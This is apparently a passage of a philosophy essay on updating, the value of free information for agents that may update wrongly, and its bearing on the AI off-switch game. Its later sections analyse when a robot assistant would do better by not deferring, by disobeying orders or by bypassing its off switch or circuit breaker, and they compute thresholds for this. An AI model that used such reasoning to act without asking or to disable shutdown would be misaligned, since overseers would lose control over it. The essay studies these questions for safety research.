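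A natural plan is to become certain that it is the friend on seeing the friend, and to stay at 0.5 on seeing a stranger. Half of all strangers will trigger the response meant for the friend, so this plan has an expected squared error of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for staying at 0.5 without looking. The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is the friend on seeing the friend, and to be certain that it is a stranger on seeing a stranger. Its expected squared error is 0.17, because two out of three people who trigger the first response will be the friend, and only strangers trigger the second. The credence of 2/3 doesn't come from conditionalizing on either "this is my friend" or "this is a stranger".

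The same method would help an alarm agent that looks up its new credence in a stored table. Suppose a fault makes it read the wrong row one time in ten. Silence is about nine times as common as ringing, so about half of its reads of the "alarm" row will be mistakes. The best number to store in that row is therefore about 0.046, not 0.092. An agent that followed the textbook and stored the exact posteriors would expect to be less accurate.

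Only a fault whose effect depends on the plan, like the misread table, can make a different plan better. A power surge that occasionally sets the agent's credence to 0.5, whatever it had planned, adds the same expected error to every plan. Planning to conditionalize is therefore still best, as long as surges are no more common when the part is faulty or the alarm is ringing.

Sometimes the best plan depends on how we measure accuracy. Isaacs and Russell describe someone whose brother has applied to a music school. If the brother wins a competition, his chance of admission is 90 percent, but this person is too emotionally involved to hold a credence of 0.9. Aiming for 0.8 or more leads to certainty, and aiming for anything between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to 0.5. After a win, certainty has an expected squared error of 0.1, which is better than the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. The logarithmic score,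 which is also strictly proper, favours 0.5 because it gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood. An agent that can't adopt the credence it aims for therefore needs to decide how bad it is to be confidently wrong, which Greaves and Wallace's agents never have to do.

### Agents that can't tell what they have learned

Besides responding wrongly to its evidence, an agent may be wrong about what its evidence is. According to a view called externalism, an agent's evidence doesn't always settle what that evidence is. The standard example is Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock. Suppose its single hand has twelve possible positions, and you can tell at a glance where it is to within one step. If the hand is at 2, your evidence is that it is at 1, 2 or 3. If it is at 3, your evidence is that it is at 2, 3 or 4.

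If you knew that your evidence was exactly "1, 2 or 3", you could work out that the hand was at 2, because no other position gives that evidence. Schoenfield proved in 2017 that the most accurate rule to follow in cases like this is to conditionalize on having learned E, instead of on E itself. For the clock, that means being certain of the hand's exact position.

This seems to force externalists to give up either conditionalization or the idea that accuracy determines how to update. Schultheis (2025) argues in *Accurate Updating* that they needn't accept this reasoning, because Schoenfield's result is about following a rule, not adopting one. Someone who adopts the more ambitious rule may mistake "1, 2 or 3" for "2, 3 or 4" and become certain of the wrong position.

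Schultheis then gives a new argument for the same dilemma, using a version of the ambitious rule that also conditionalizes on having identified the evidence correctly. If an agent is certain of identifying its evidence correctly, adopting this version is strictly better than adopting conditionalization. The expected errors of both plans change smoothly as the agent's confidence falls, so this version must still be better when the agent is slightly less than certain.

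In the clock example, we can calculate how confident the agent must be of identifying the position correctly before it should plan to be certain of it. Let q be the probability that it does, with the remaining probability split equally between the two neighbouring positions, and let the error be the sum of the squared errors for all twelve positions. Planning to be certain of the position has an expected error of 2(1 − q). Planning to spread credence equally over the three positions has an error of 2/3 whatever q is, so certainty is better if q is above 2/3. Isaacs and Russell set q at 1/3 and find that the best plan is to conditionalize on the three positions.

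When q is between 1/3 and 1, neither certainty nor conditionalizing is the best plan. The agent should give credence q to the position it thinks it sees and split the rest between the neighbouring positions. At q = 0.9, this plan's error is 0.185, compared with 0.2 for certainty and 0.667 for conditionalizing. Conditionalizing does badly here because the credences it prescribes don't depend on how reliably the agent reads the clock.

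Schultheis reports that Pablo Zendejas Medina, in *Just As Planned* (2023), argues that the dilemma arises only if we accept a principle about the coherence of plans, and that we shouldn't accept this principle. He defends conditionalization as a conditional plan, a plan for what to believe if a certain condition holds.

### A bad plan but a good disposition

Schoenfield held that conditionalization is a good plan to follow but a bad plan to make. In her 2025 draft for the Aristotelian Society, Sophie Horowitz argues that it is not a good plan to follow either. Judging a plan by the results of carrying it out means supposing that one has carried it out. This supposition brings in information that conditionalization leaves out, in particular that the agent has learned the evidence and adopted the credence the plan recommends.

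The credence you adopt can affect what is true. In one of Horowitz's examples, she is choosing between a red salamander and a spotted one, and she likes you to be right. She will buy the red one if you are certain that her pet will be red, and toss a coin if you are neutral. A credence of 0.5 seems rational but has a squared error of 0.25, whereas being certain of red would make that belief true and leave no error. The best plan to follow is therefore to be certain without any evidence, which looks irrational. Horowitz credits Jennifer Carr with an earlier discussion of this problem.

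Following a rational plan also implies that the credence it recommends is rational, so an agent judging the plan would have to ignore any evidence that the credence is not rational. *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* derives a similar result. If the robot's designer is certain which plan is rational, she will make the robot certain of it too, because this gives the robot another true belief. Every rational agent would then be certain which credences its evidence supports. In *A Modesty Proposal*, Carr argues that accuracy arguments are hard to reconcile with doubt about which credences are rational. This doubt differs from Neth's modesty, since an agent could be certain that conditionalization is rational and still doubt that it will conditionalize.

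Judging plans by the results of attempting them doesn't support conditionalization either, because Schoenfield used that standard to argue for calibrating. This is why Horowitz defends only the disposition to conditionalize. We can assess a disposition from the outside, by asking whether the agent's response to what it has learned makes sense given what it believed earlier. Suppose someone thinks that a pet lizard would be green, and then learns that the pet is a lizard. They pass this test if they become confident that it is green, and fail if they become confident that it is blue. The test doesn't require the agent to use facts it hasn't learned, such as which credence it is about to adopt.

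The salamander problem rarely affects machines like the alarm agent, whose credence doesn't influence whether the part is faulty. But these machines can still fail to update as planned, and calling conditionalization a disposition doesn't remove that risk. A designer still has to choose which dispositions to build from unreliable parts. Isaacs and Russell compare choosing an updating rule to designing a robot. Whether the best robot anyone can build conditionalizes depends on the parts available.

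## Can the chance of malfunction make free information harmful?

An agent that may update badly can be right to protect itself by not looking at evidence, even when the evidence is true and free. The risk of looking depends on how often the agent errs and how much harm an error would do. At the error rates of good hardware, this risk matters only when a correct update would gain almost nothing or a faulty one would be disastrous.

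### Good's theorem

The standard argument for gathering free information is a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. If an agent maximises expected utility and can learn something for free before it chooses, then by its present credences it never expects to do worse by learning first than by choosing now. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Janina Hosiasson had proved the central result in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey knew it but never published it.

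"Free" means that learning changes neither the available acts nor the utilities of their outcomes. The agent must also learn the true member of an evidence partition. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of an act f by the agent's present credences, and EU(f given E) for its expected utility by those credences conditional on E. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let f* be the best act now. Its expected utility is the average of EU(f* given E) over everything the agent might learn, weighted by p(E).
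2. An agent that learns E and conditionalizes picks the act with the highest EU(f given E). This is at least as high as EU(f* given E).
3. The agent therefore does at least as well as f* whatever it learns, and so at least as well on average:

sum over E of p(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is strictly greater unless a single act would be best whatever the agent learned. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. The government will do at least as well by picking the best tax system for each American state separately as by imposing one system on the whole country.

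In the alarm example as it stands, listening is worth nothing to a healthy agent, which keeps the machine running whether or not the alarm rings. Suppose instead that replacing the part has a utility of −5. If the agent chooses now, it keeps the machine running, with an expected utility of −1. If it listens first, it replaces the part when the alarm rings and otherwise keeps the machine running:

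0.0981 × (−5) + 0.9019 × (−0.11) ≈ −0.59

Listening is therefore worth about 0.41.

The theorem is about expected utility, and true evidence can still lead an agent to a worse outcome. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors has a utility of 8, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without further evidence, they would stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, they will go out, and if it is windy they will get 6 instead of 8. But before they learn whether it is raining, their expected utility is about 9.3 if they will find out and 8 if they won't.

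### What the agent has to be certain of

The second step of the proof uses EU(f given E) both to predict which act the agent will choose and to measure how good that act is. This works only if the agent is certain that, after learning E, it will act on its present credences given E. With other credences, it might pick an act worse than f*.

Skyrms made this assumption explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must believe with probability one that it will conditionalize and that it will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. To show how the first belief could fail, Skyrms imagines a prisoner of the *Star Trek* villain Khan. The prisoner firmly believes Khan is about to insert a "mindworm" into their brain, which will make them conditionalize on the opposite of what they learn. The second belief fails for a compulsive loser, who conditionalizes correctly but then picks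 the act with the lowest expected utility.

With the cheaper replacement part in the alarm example, both would keep the machine running when the alarm rang and replace the part when the alarm was silent, for an expected utility of about −5.4. If they foresaw this, they should choose now and get −1 instead.

Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even if the agent isn't certain it will conditionalize, as long as it satisfies van Fraassen's Reflection for all its later credences at once. The act that looks best later is then also best by the agent's present credences, conditional on its having those later ones. The proof can therefore use the later credences in place of the evidence, however the agent arrives at them. An agent that fears losing its prior can't use this version of the theorem, because it doesn't trust its later credences.

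Free information can still harm an agent that is certain it will conditionalize. Ahmed and Salow use the unmarked clock, which an agent can read only to within one step. Suppose the agent can buy a bet that the hand is at an odd number or a bet that it is at an even number, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Before looking, neither is worth buying. If the hand is at an even number, two of the three positions that a look leaves open are odd, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident of an odd number and buys the losing bet. The reverse happens at odd numbers, so the agent is certain to lose 60 cents if it looks, even though it updates correctly. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the things the agent might learn overlap and so don't form a partition.

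### Two coins

Neth constructs cases in which the evidence forms a partition and only the agent's doubt about its updating could make free information harmful. In one case, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. She can choose to see the first toss before deciding.

If she decides now, she declines, since either bet has an expected value of −50 cents. If she sees the first toss and conditionalizes, she still declines, because the tosses are independent. But she gives a probability of ε to committing the gambler's fallacy. In that case, after seeing heads she will be 0.9 confident of tails, and the bet on tails will seem to be worth 70 cents. By her present lights it is worth −50 cents, so the expected value of looking is

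ε × (−1/2) + (1 − ε) × 0 = −ε/2

Ann does better not to look, however small ε is. This holds even if she never commits the fallacy, because the calculation depends only on her credence that she might.

The first toss was irrelevant to that decision, so Neth gives a second case in which it matters. The coin has an unknown bias, and seeing heads should raise Ann's credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. She can decline to bet, bet $1 at even odds, or take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. With probability ε she will give the first toss too much weight. Neth sets her inflated credence at 0.9, but the two bets are equally attractive at 0.9, so the example needs a slightly higher credence, such as 0.95.

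| Bet on heads | Expected value at 1/2 | At 2/3 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Win $1 or lose $1 | $0 | $0.33 | $0.90 |
| Win $2 or lose $10 | −$4 | −$2 | $1.40 |

If Ann conditionalizes after seeing heads, she takes the even bet, which is worth 1/3 of a dollar. If she overweights the evidence, she takes the very risky bet, which by her present lights is worth −$2 given heads. The case of tails is the same. Looking is therefore worth

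(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

This is negative when ε is above 1/7. Below that, Ann should look, even though she might misuse what she sees.

### Measuring the value of information for a fallible agent

The usual definition of the value of information is the left side of Good's inequality minus the right. It can never be negative, because it assumes that the agent will choose the best act given the evidence. Neth's general value of information drops this assumption. It is the expected utility, by the agent's present credences, of whatever act it will choose after learning, minus the expected utility of the best act now. With one further assumption about errors, explained below, this becomes

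V = sum over E of p(E) × [sum over f of p(choose f given E) × EU(f given E)] − max EU(f)

The agent's doubts about itself affect V through p(choose f given E). If it is certain that it will conditionalize, it gives probability 1 to choosing the best act given E, and V equals the usual value of information. Otherwise, the inner sum is an average over acts, some of which may be worse. An average can't exceed the largest number being averaged, so doubt never raises V above the usual value.

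Neth also proves that for every modest agent there is some choice in which V is negative. The proof constructs a bet that the agent will take only if it updates incorrectly. Suppose the alarm agent's correct credence in a fault after ringing is 0.092, but it may arrive at 0.909. Suppose also that it is offered a bet that wins 1 if the part is faulty, loses 1 if it is sound, and pays nothing if the alarm stays silent. The bet is attractive only at credences above 0.5, so the agent would refuse it now or after a correct update. It would accept only after an incorrect update, when the bet's expected value under the correct credence would be 0.092 − 0.908, or about −0.82.

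The same construction works for any error. Suppose the right credence is r and the agent's wrong credence q is higher. A bet that wins a or loses b is attractive when the agent's credence is above b/(a + b). Some choice of a and b always puts this threshold between r and q, so the agent accepts a bet it should reject. If q is below r, a bet on the opposite outcome has the same effect. Neth assumes that outcomes exist with every utility from 0 to 1, so the required odds are available.

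The further assumption is that, once the agent has learned E, its errors are independent of which act is actually best. In Neth's example of a violation, someone sees a coin land heads and then correctly foresees tails on the next toss. This person does better by departing from conditionalization.

A hardware fault could also violate the assumption. Suppose, as before, that replacing the part has a utility of −20, and that a faulty part tends to overheat the memory cell beside it. After an alarm, the agent loses its prior one time in ten if the part is faulty, but only one time in a thousand if it is sound. Losing the prior therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 100, from 10:99 to 1000:99, which is a probability of about 0.91. By accident, the damaged agent has almost exactly this credence and correctly decides to replace the part. Listening to the alarm therefore has some value for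 an agent that may break in this way, even though it has none for a healthy agent.

When the assumption does hold, Skyrms's weaker condition does not help. An error then gives no information about the best act beyond what E gives, so the agent can trust its later credences only if it expects them to be the ones that conditionalization prescribes.

### How much does a tiny error rate matter?

Let g be what the agent gains, compared with choosing now, if it learns and updates soundly. Let l be what it loses if it learns and updates faultily. With an error probability of ε, learning is worth

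(1 − ε)g − εl

This is negative when ε(g + l) is greater than g, so learning is harmful in expectation when

ε > g / (g + l)

| Decision | Gain g | Loss l | Learning hurts when ε is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 0.33 | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| Alarm, with replacement at −5 | 0.41 | 4 | About 1 in 11 |
| A loss 999,999,999 times the gain | 1 | 999,999,999 | 1 in a billion |

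The alarm agent with the cheaper part loses 4 if its prior disappears, because it then replaces the part even after silence. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its prior, listening would still be worth about 0.405, compared with 0.41 for an agent that couldn't fail. If the chance of malfunction were one in a billion, an agent with a relevant question to ask should refuse the answer only if the loss from a faulty update would be about a billion times the gain from a sound one.

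The fair coin has a threshold of zero because the information could not have helped. The bet in Neth's proof has the same feature, which is why the proof works for any error rate. But the size of the loss depends on the error rate. In the alarm version of the bet, listening is worth

0.0981 × ε × (−0.82) ≈ −0.08ε

With ε at one in a thousand, this is −0.00008, and at one in a billion it is −0.00000000008. More generally, suppose a faulty update can leave the agent at most L worse off than the best act now. Since a sound update never makes it expect to do worse, V can't fall below −εL as long as errors are independent of which act is best. At an error rate of one in a billion, a mistake would have to cost $10 million for the expected loss to reach one cent.

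Neth writes that "any non-zero probability of failing to conditionalize means trouble for Good". This is true of Good's principle that free information is never harmful, but for a reliable agent the trouble is limited to decisions where the information is nearly useless or the stakes are enormous. An agent whose errors could be catastrophic can't dismiss the problem just because its error rate ε is low, since the possible loss L may be large enough to outweigh the low probability.

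All of these figures compare learning with choosing now, but an agent can't always choose now. Suppose the alarm agent, for which replacing the part has a utility of −20, has to decide next week and may lose its prior before then, whether or not it listens. If it loses the prior and hasn't listened, its credence in a fault will be 0.5 and it will replace the part, for a utility of −20. If it loses the prior but has listened, it will replace the part only when the alarm rings, and its expected utility is about −2.1, because the alarm makes up for much of the information it has lost.

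So when a fault can occur regardless of the evidence, the agent can protect itself by deciding early but not by staying ignorant. Ignorance protects against errors that the evidence itself triggers, such as the gambler's fallacy. Neth's argument therefore applies better to human biases than to memory failures, although a fault in the circuit that processes new evidence would behave more like a bias.

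### Errors that leave information harmless

Some agents that don't conditionalize can still safely accept free information in a large class of decisions. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) contrasts overreaction, where an agent moves further from its prior than the evidence warrants, with underreaction, where it stops between its prior and the correct posterior.

Information can harm an agent that overreacts to it. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, an agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis and can take a gamble that pays 20 if the hypothesis is true and −30 if it is false. The gamble is worth taking only above a credence of 0.6. The evidence warrants a rise to 0.5625, but the agent raises its credence to 0.625 and gambles, for an expected loss of 1.875. An agent that underreacts may miss a gamble it should have taken, but it then does only what it would have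 done without the evidence.

Braghieri (2023) shows in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* that, for a yes-or-no question and a signal with two values, information is harmless in every decision if and only if each of the agent's possible new credences lies between the prior and the correct posterior. Braghieri's agents don't know that they are biased, and an outside observer judges how well they do. In Neth's cases, the agent makes that judgement using its own present credences.

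The alarm agent that loses its prior fails this test both when the alarm rings and when it stays silent. Its credence rises too far after a ring, and it rises after silence when it should fall. An agent that gives too little weight to both the prior and the alarm also fails, because its credence rises too far after a ring. An agent that gives too little weight only to the alarm passes the test.

This is compatible with Neth's theorem, even though the theorem covers every kind of error, including underreaction, because the two results concern different decisions. Whitmeyer's payoffs depend only on whether the hypothesis is true, whereas the bet in Neth's proof pays nothing unless the agent learns a particular thing. Suppose an underreacting agent's credence in a fault rises from 0.01 to only 0.05 when the alarm rings. It is offered a bet that wins 7 if the part is sound and loses 93 if it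 is faulty, which is attractive when its credence in a fault is below 0.07. The agent would take this bet whether or not it listens, so listening does no harm. If the bet is instead cancelled whenever the alarm is silent, the agent refuses it in advance, because its present credence in a fault given ringing is 0.092. But if it listens and the alarm rings, its credence will be 0.05 and it will accept the bet, so listening is harmful.

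Even in Whitmeyer's class of decisions, an agent that underreacts can do worse with more information than with less. For example, an agent facing the same gamble might always move its credence half as far as it should. One experiment justifies a credence of either 0 or 3/4, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. A more informative experiment splits the second result into 5/8 and 7/8, each with a probability of 1/3. In the first experiment, the agent moves to 0.625 when it should move to 3/4, but it still gambles, so the experiment is worth 5. In the second, it gambles after 7/8 but wrongly declines after 5/8, so the experiment is worth only about 4.6, which is still better than no information. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct posterior in a fixed way, only Bayes's theorem guarantees both that more information never hurts and that it is always strictly useful in some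 decision.

These results give designers a reason to build systems that keep their prior credence when updating fails. An agent that does this after detecting an error underreacts to the evidence as much as possible. It wastes the evidence, but if the payoffs of its decision don't depend on the evidence itself, it can't expect to do worse than if it had never looked.

### Does Good's theorem apply to fallible agents at all?

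One reply to Neth is that Good's theorem is about perfectly rational agents, not agents like Ann. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) writes that philosophers usually take the theorem to compare what a perfectly rational agent would choose with more information and with less. He says it is "obviously false" if read as a claim about imperfectly rational agents.

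Neth disputes the principle that rational agents may always accept free information, not the mathematics. He thinks Ann is rational when she doubts her future self. If it can be rational to doubt oneself in this way, Pruss's reading defends the theorem but not the principle.

Pruss also sees a difficulty in his own reading. In evidential decision theory, an option's value is the expected utility given that the agent chooses it. A perfectly rational agent has no chance of choosing the worse option, so that option's value is undefined. He suggests that one could probably extend the theorem to imperfect agents as they approach perfection, though he would prefer not to have to. For errors in updating, the bound of −εL gives such a result, since with fixed stakes the possible harm goes to zero as ε does.

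Another reply restricts the principle to "resolute" agents, who are certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. Ye defends this version in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. It would cover someone who decides now to replace the part if the alarm rings and then does so, whatever they have come to believe. Engineers could get the same effect by wiring the alarm to a relay that starts the replacement, so that no credence has to change. But relays can stick, so a physical agent can't be certain of following its plan either. Ye sets aside agents who doubt their own updating.

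One might also object that Ann is avoiding responsibility, since she could resolve not to commit the fallacy instead of treating her reasoning as outside her control. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, discusses a similar worry about someone who doesn't phone their mother on Mother's Day because they expect to say something cruel. White thinks people can legitimately use such predictions to manage their flaws, provided they don't use them as an excuse to take advantage of their own expected wrongdoing. The worry concerns voluntary conduct, so it doesn't apply to an agent that fears a stroke or a bad memory cell. The gambler's fallacy is an intermediate case, because people can't choose their credences at will but can learn to check them.

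Neth draws a further conclusion about rival decision theories. Philosophers often object to these theories because they sometimes recommend refusing free information. Since expected utility theory does so too, Neth thinks the objection loses much of its force. Ye gives an example of such a refusal from Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes:

| | Probability 1/6 | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/2 |
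|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With one natural degree of caution, the agent prefers the first lottery, by 0.28 to 0.14. If it learned that the third column had not come up, it would switch to the second lottery, because the chance of 4 would then outweigh the risk of −1. If the third column had come up, both lotteries would pay nothing. Finding out about the column therefore amounts to choosing the second lottery, so the agent refuses to find out.

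The risk-weighted agent refuses information even though it is certain that it will conditionalize. Ann refuses it only because she thinks she might mishandle it, and she would accept it if she were guaranteed to update correctly. The objection to risk-weighted theory therefore still has some force against refusing evidence that one knows one will handle correctly.

### Medical tests, share prices and students' names

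Neth suggests that modesty explains why real people avoid information. A patient might decline a blood test because she fears she would read a trend into a random rise within the normal range and end up with more tests and unnecessary treatment. An investor might check share prices less than daily to avoid reacting to small movements. A teacher might mark essays without seeing the names, because knowing that George got an A last time could influence his new mark too much. Someone might avoid social media because companies select even the true information there to influence what people do.

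Neth says that modesty is a particularly plausible explanation of these cases, but that he has no conclusive argument for it. People also refuse medical tests because they distrust doctors or dread bad news. Checking share prices is stressful, so it isn't free. Other possible explanations are a risk-weighted attitude like the one above, and credences too vague for a single number to represent.

The threshold g/(g + l) gives some idea of where Neth's explanation works best. A long-term investor gains almost nothing from today's prices but could lose a good deal by selling in a panic, so even a small chance of overreacting is a good reason not to look. If a disease is serious but treatable when caught early, updating correctly on a test result could save the patient's life. Refusing the test would then make sense only if the patient were very likely to misread the result, or if misreading it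 would do very great harm. If many people refuse such tests, dread seems a more likely reason.

One could also test the explanations against each other. Suppose a clinic offered to report only the correct probability of illness and the treatment it justified. A patient who feared misreading the result should accept the test, while one who dreaded bad news would still refuse. The second patient might agree if the clinic promised to call only when treatment was necessary. A patient with a risk-weighted attitude could refuse even if guaranteed to update correctly.

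Blind grading is a better example for Neth's purpose when a teacher chooses to cover the names than when a university imposes it. The university is deciding what someone else should learn, and Neth notes that Good's argument doesn't cover such decisions. The same problem affects the example of a patient who fears that the doctor will misread a result.

Fairness is a rival explanation that does not depend on error. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz discusses an apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and political demands to withhold details such as an applicant's sex. Someone who makes such a demand may think it wrong to judge a person by a group's record, even if the record is accurate and the judge would weigh it correctly. If fairness is the reason for hiding names, proof that a marker always conditionalizes would not be a reason to reveal them.

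## What does this change for an AI system that is meant to let itself be switched off?

Good's theorem is about gathering evidence before a decision, but a well-known proposal in AI safety uses the same reasoning to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the worry behind it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

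### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggested making the robot unsure of what people want. Their game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility. It is considering an action that has utility U for the human. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

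- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The payoff is U if the human approves and 0 if she switches the robot off.

A rational human approves exactly when U is zero or more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such a human, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. Compared with acting at once, deferring prevents the harmful actions, and compared with switching off, it keeps the beneficial ones. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is therefore the smaller of these two quantities:

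- the probability that U is positive, times its average size when positive
- the probability that U is negative, times its average size when negative

The proof requires the human's choice to depend on U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would be a mixture of acting and not acting, which can't be better than the better of the two. The human's decision is useful because the robot can learn from it whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem about the value of information.

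In Russell's example, which Neth retells, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, in which case the booking has an average utility of 30. Deferring to her therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

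Rob should ask even if it is already fairly sure of the answer. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90 percent confident that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Deferring is worth 0.5 more because it avoids the 10 percent chance of booking a hotel she would dislike, which would be worth −5 to her on average.

### A robot that may mishandle the answer

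Neth argues that advanced AI systems won't be certain that they will conditionalize, because exact updating is intractable and they will plausibly realise that their updating can go wrong. Good's theorem then doesn't apply to them, so a system like Rob isn't guaranteed to want to find out what Alice prefers.

Neth doesn't work out how likely a failed update would have to be in the hotel example, but the numbers above are enough to calculate it. Suppose Rob will invert Alice's answer with probability d, becoming certain of "no" when she says "yes" and of "yes" when she says "no". With the range from −10 to 90, deferring is worth

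0.9 × 45 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × (−5) × d = 40.5 − 41d

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob does better to book without asking when d is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how confident Rob is initially.

| Range of utilities | Chance that Alice likes the hotel | Booking at once | Deferring, with no errors | Deferring is worse if d is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
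| −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

If Rob had a one-in-a-billion chance of inverting an answer, that risk would give it a reason not to ask only if it were already about 99.997 percent sure that Alice wanted the hotel.

The direction of the errors matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who sometimes picks the worse option, with an error rate that can differ between good and bad proposals. The same formula applies to a faulty robot. If Rob mistakes a "yes" for a "no" with probability m and a "no" for a "yes" with probability n, deferring is worth 40.5(1 − m) − 0.5n. When m is zero, this is at least 40 for any n.

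So if Rob's only fault is that it sometimes takes "no" for "yes", it still has no reason to avoid asking, but it will sometimes book a hotel that Alice has refused. An incentive to defer therefore doesn't guarantee a working off switch. Making Rob certain that it will conditionalize has a similar drawback. Rob would set both m and n at zero and so would always ask, but it could still mishandle the answer.

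This assumes that Rob has to process Alice's answer before anything happens. Neth notes in a footnote that the game can also be interpreted so that her decision takes effect automatically. If her refusal cuts the power, Rob doesn't have to update on it, so doubts about its own updating give it no reason to disable the switch. Rob might still doubt the switch itself, and its incentive to leave a circuit breaker connected is weaker if the breaker sometimes trips by accident, though not if it sometimes fails to cut the power. Rob would do better to bypass the breaker if it expected accidental trips on more than about 1.2 percent of the bookings Alice had approved.

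### A human who may give the wrong answer

In Neth's second argument, Rob works perfectly but Alice's answer may not reflect what she wants. The line may be noisy, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and the threshold is again about 1.2 percent. The figures match because the payoff depends only on how often Rob does the opposite of what Alice wants, wherever the mistake occurs.

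The two kinds of error also combine. If Rob and Alice each independently get the answer wrong 0.7 percent of the time, neither's errors alone would make deferring worse than booking, but together they produce the wrong result about 1.4 percent of the time, which is enough to do so.

The two arguments differ in what they imply about learning. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 39.7 and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking. But Rob would lose nothing by listening to her answer and then making its own choice. If she said "no", there would still be about a 16 percent chance that she wanted the hotel, and since she could gain much more than she could lose, booking would still be worth about 2.8. Rob would book whatever she said and still have an expected utility of 40, so Good's theorem holds. Deferring is worse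 because it takes away the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway.

When Rob itself inverts the answer, listening causes the harm, because Rob acts on the mistaken credence and by then can't discount the error that produced it. This problem depends on a failure of the assumptions behind Good's theorem, whereas the problem of misleading answers would arise even for an agent that was certain to conditionalize.

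A designer might try to build Rob so that it never considers that an answer might be misleading. Neth doubts this would work, because many tasks require an AI system to have an accurate model of human psychology. One example is playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. A system that couldn't anticipate being misled would do badly at such tasks, and he thinks companies would be unlikely to use it for important work.

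### When is a robot right not to defer?

One reply is that Rob should sometimes refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, developed this point in a model where a human gives a series of orders and a robot uses them to estimate what she wants. They proved that a robot that acts on the best possible estimate does at least as well, on average, as one that simply obeys. Obeying every order is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns more, it becomes more useful because it disobeys more of her mistaken orders.

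These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of what the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking how often its own estimate would have led it to obey a human's first order. If that rate is well below 100 percent, the robot's model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

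Neth accepts that Rob's refusal to defer can be rational by Rob's own standards, and that it looks acceptable to us if Rob has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid specifying human preferences correctly in advance. If Rob's deference depends on its prior over those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

An agent with a wrong prior can lose a lot by not asking, even when it expects to gain only a little. Suppose Rob uses the range from −10 to 90 and expects 2 percent of Alice's answers to be wrong. Rob then estimates that asking would lower the expected value by about 0.3, so it books without asking. But suppose a better-informed observer would put the range at −60 to 40. On that range, booking without asking is worth −10, while asking is worth about 7.5, even with the wrong answers. Rob has lost about 17.5 in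 expected value to avoid an estimated loss of 0.3.

Carey makes a related criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. Carey describes cases in which a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents this as a debate over whether a robot's refusal to defer is a feature, as Milli and colleagues had suggested, or a bug, as Carey thought. Refusal is a feature if the robot's model of people is better than their own judgement, but people most need an off switch when that model is wrong.

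### Rare failures and real machines

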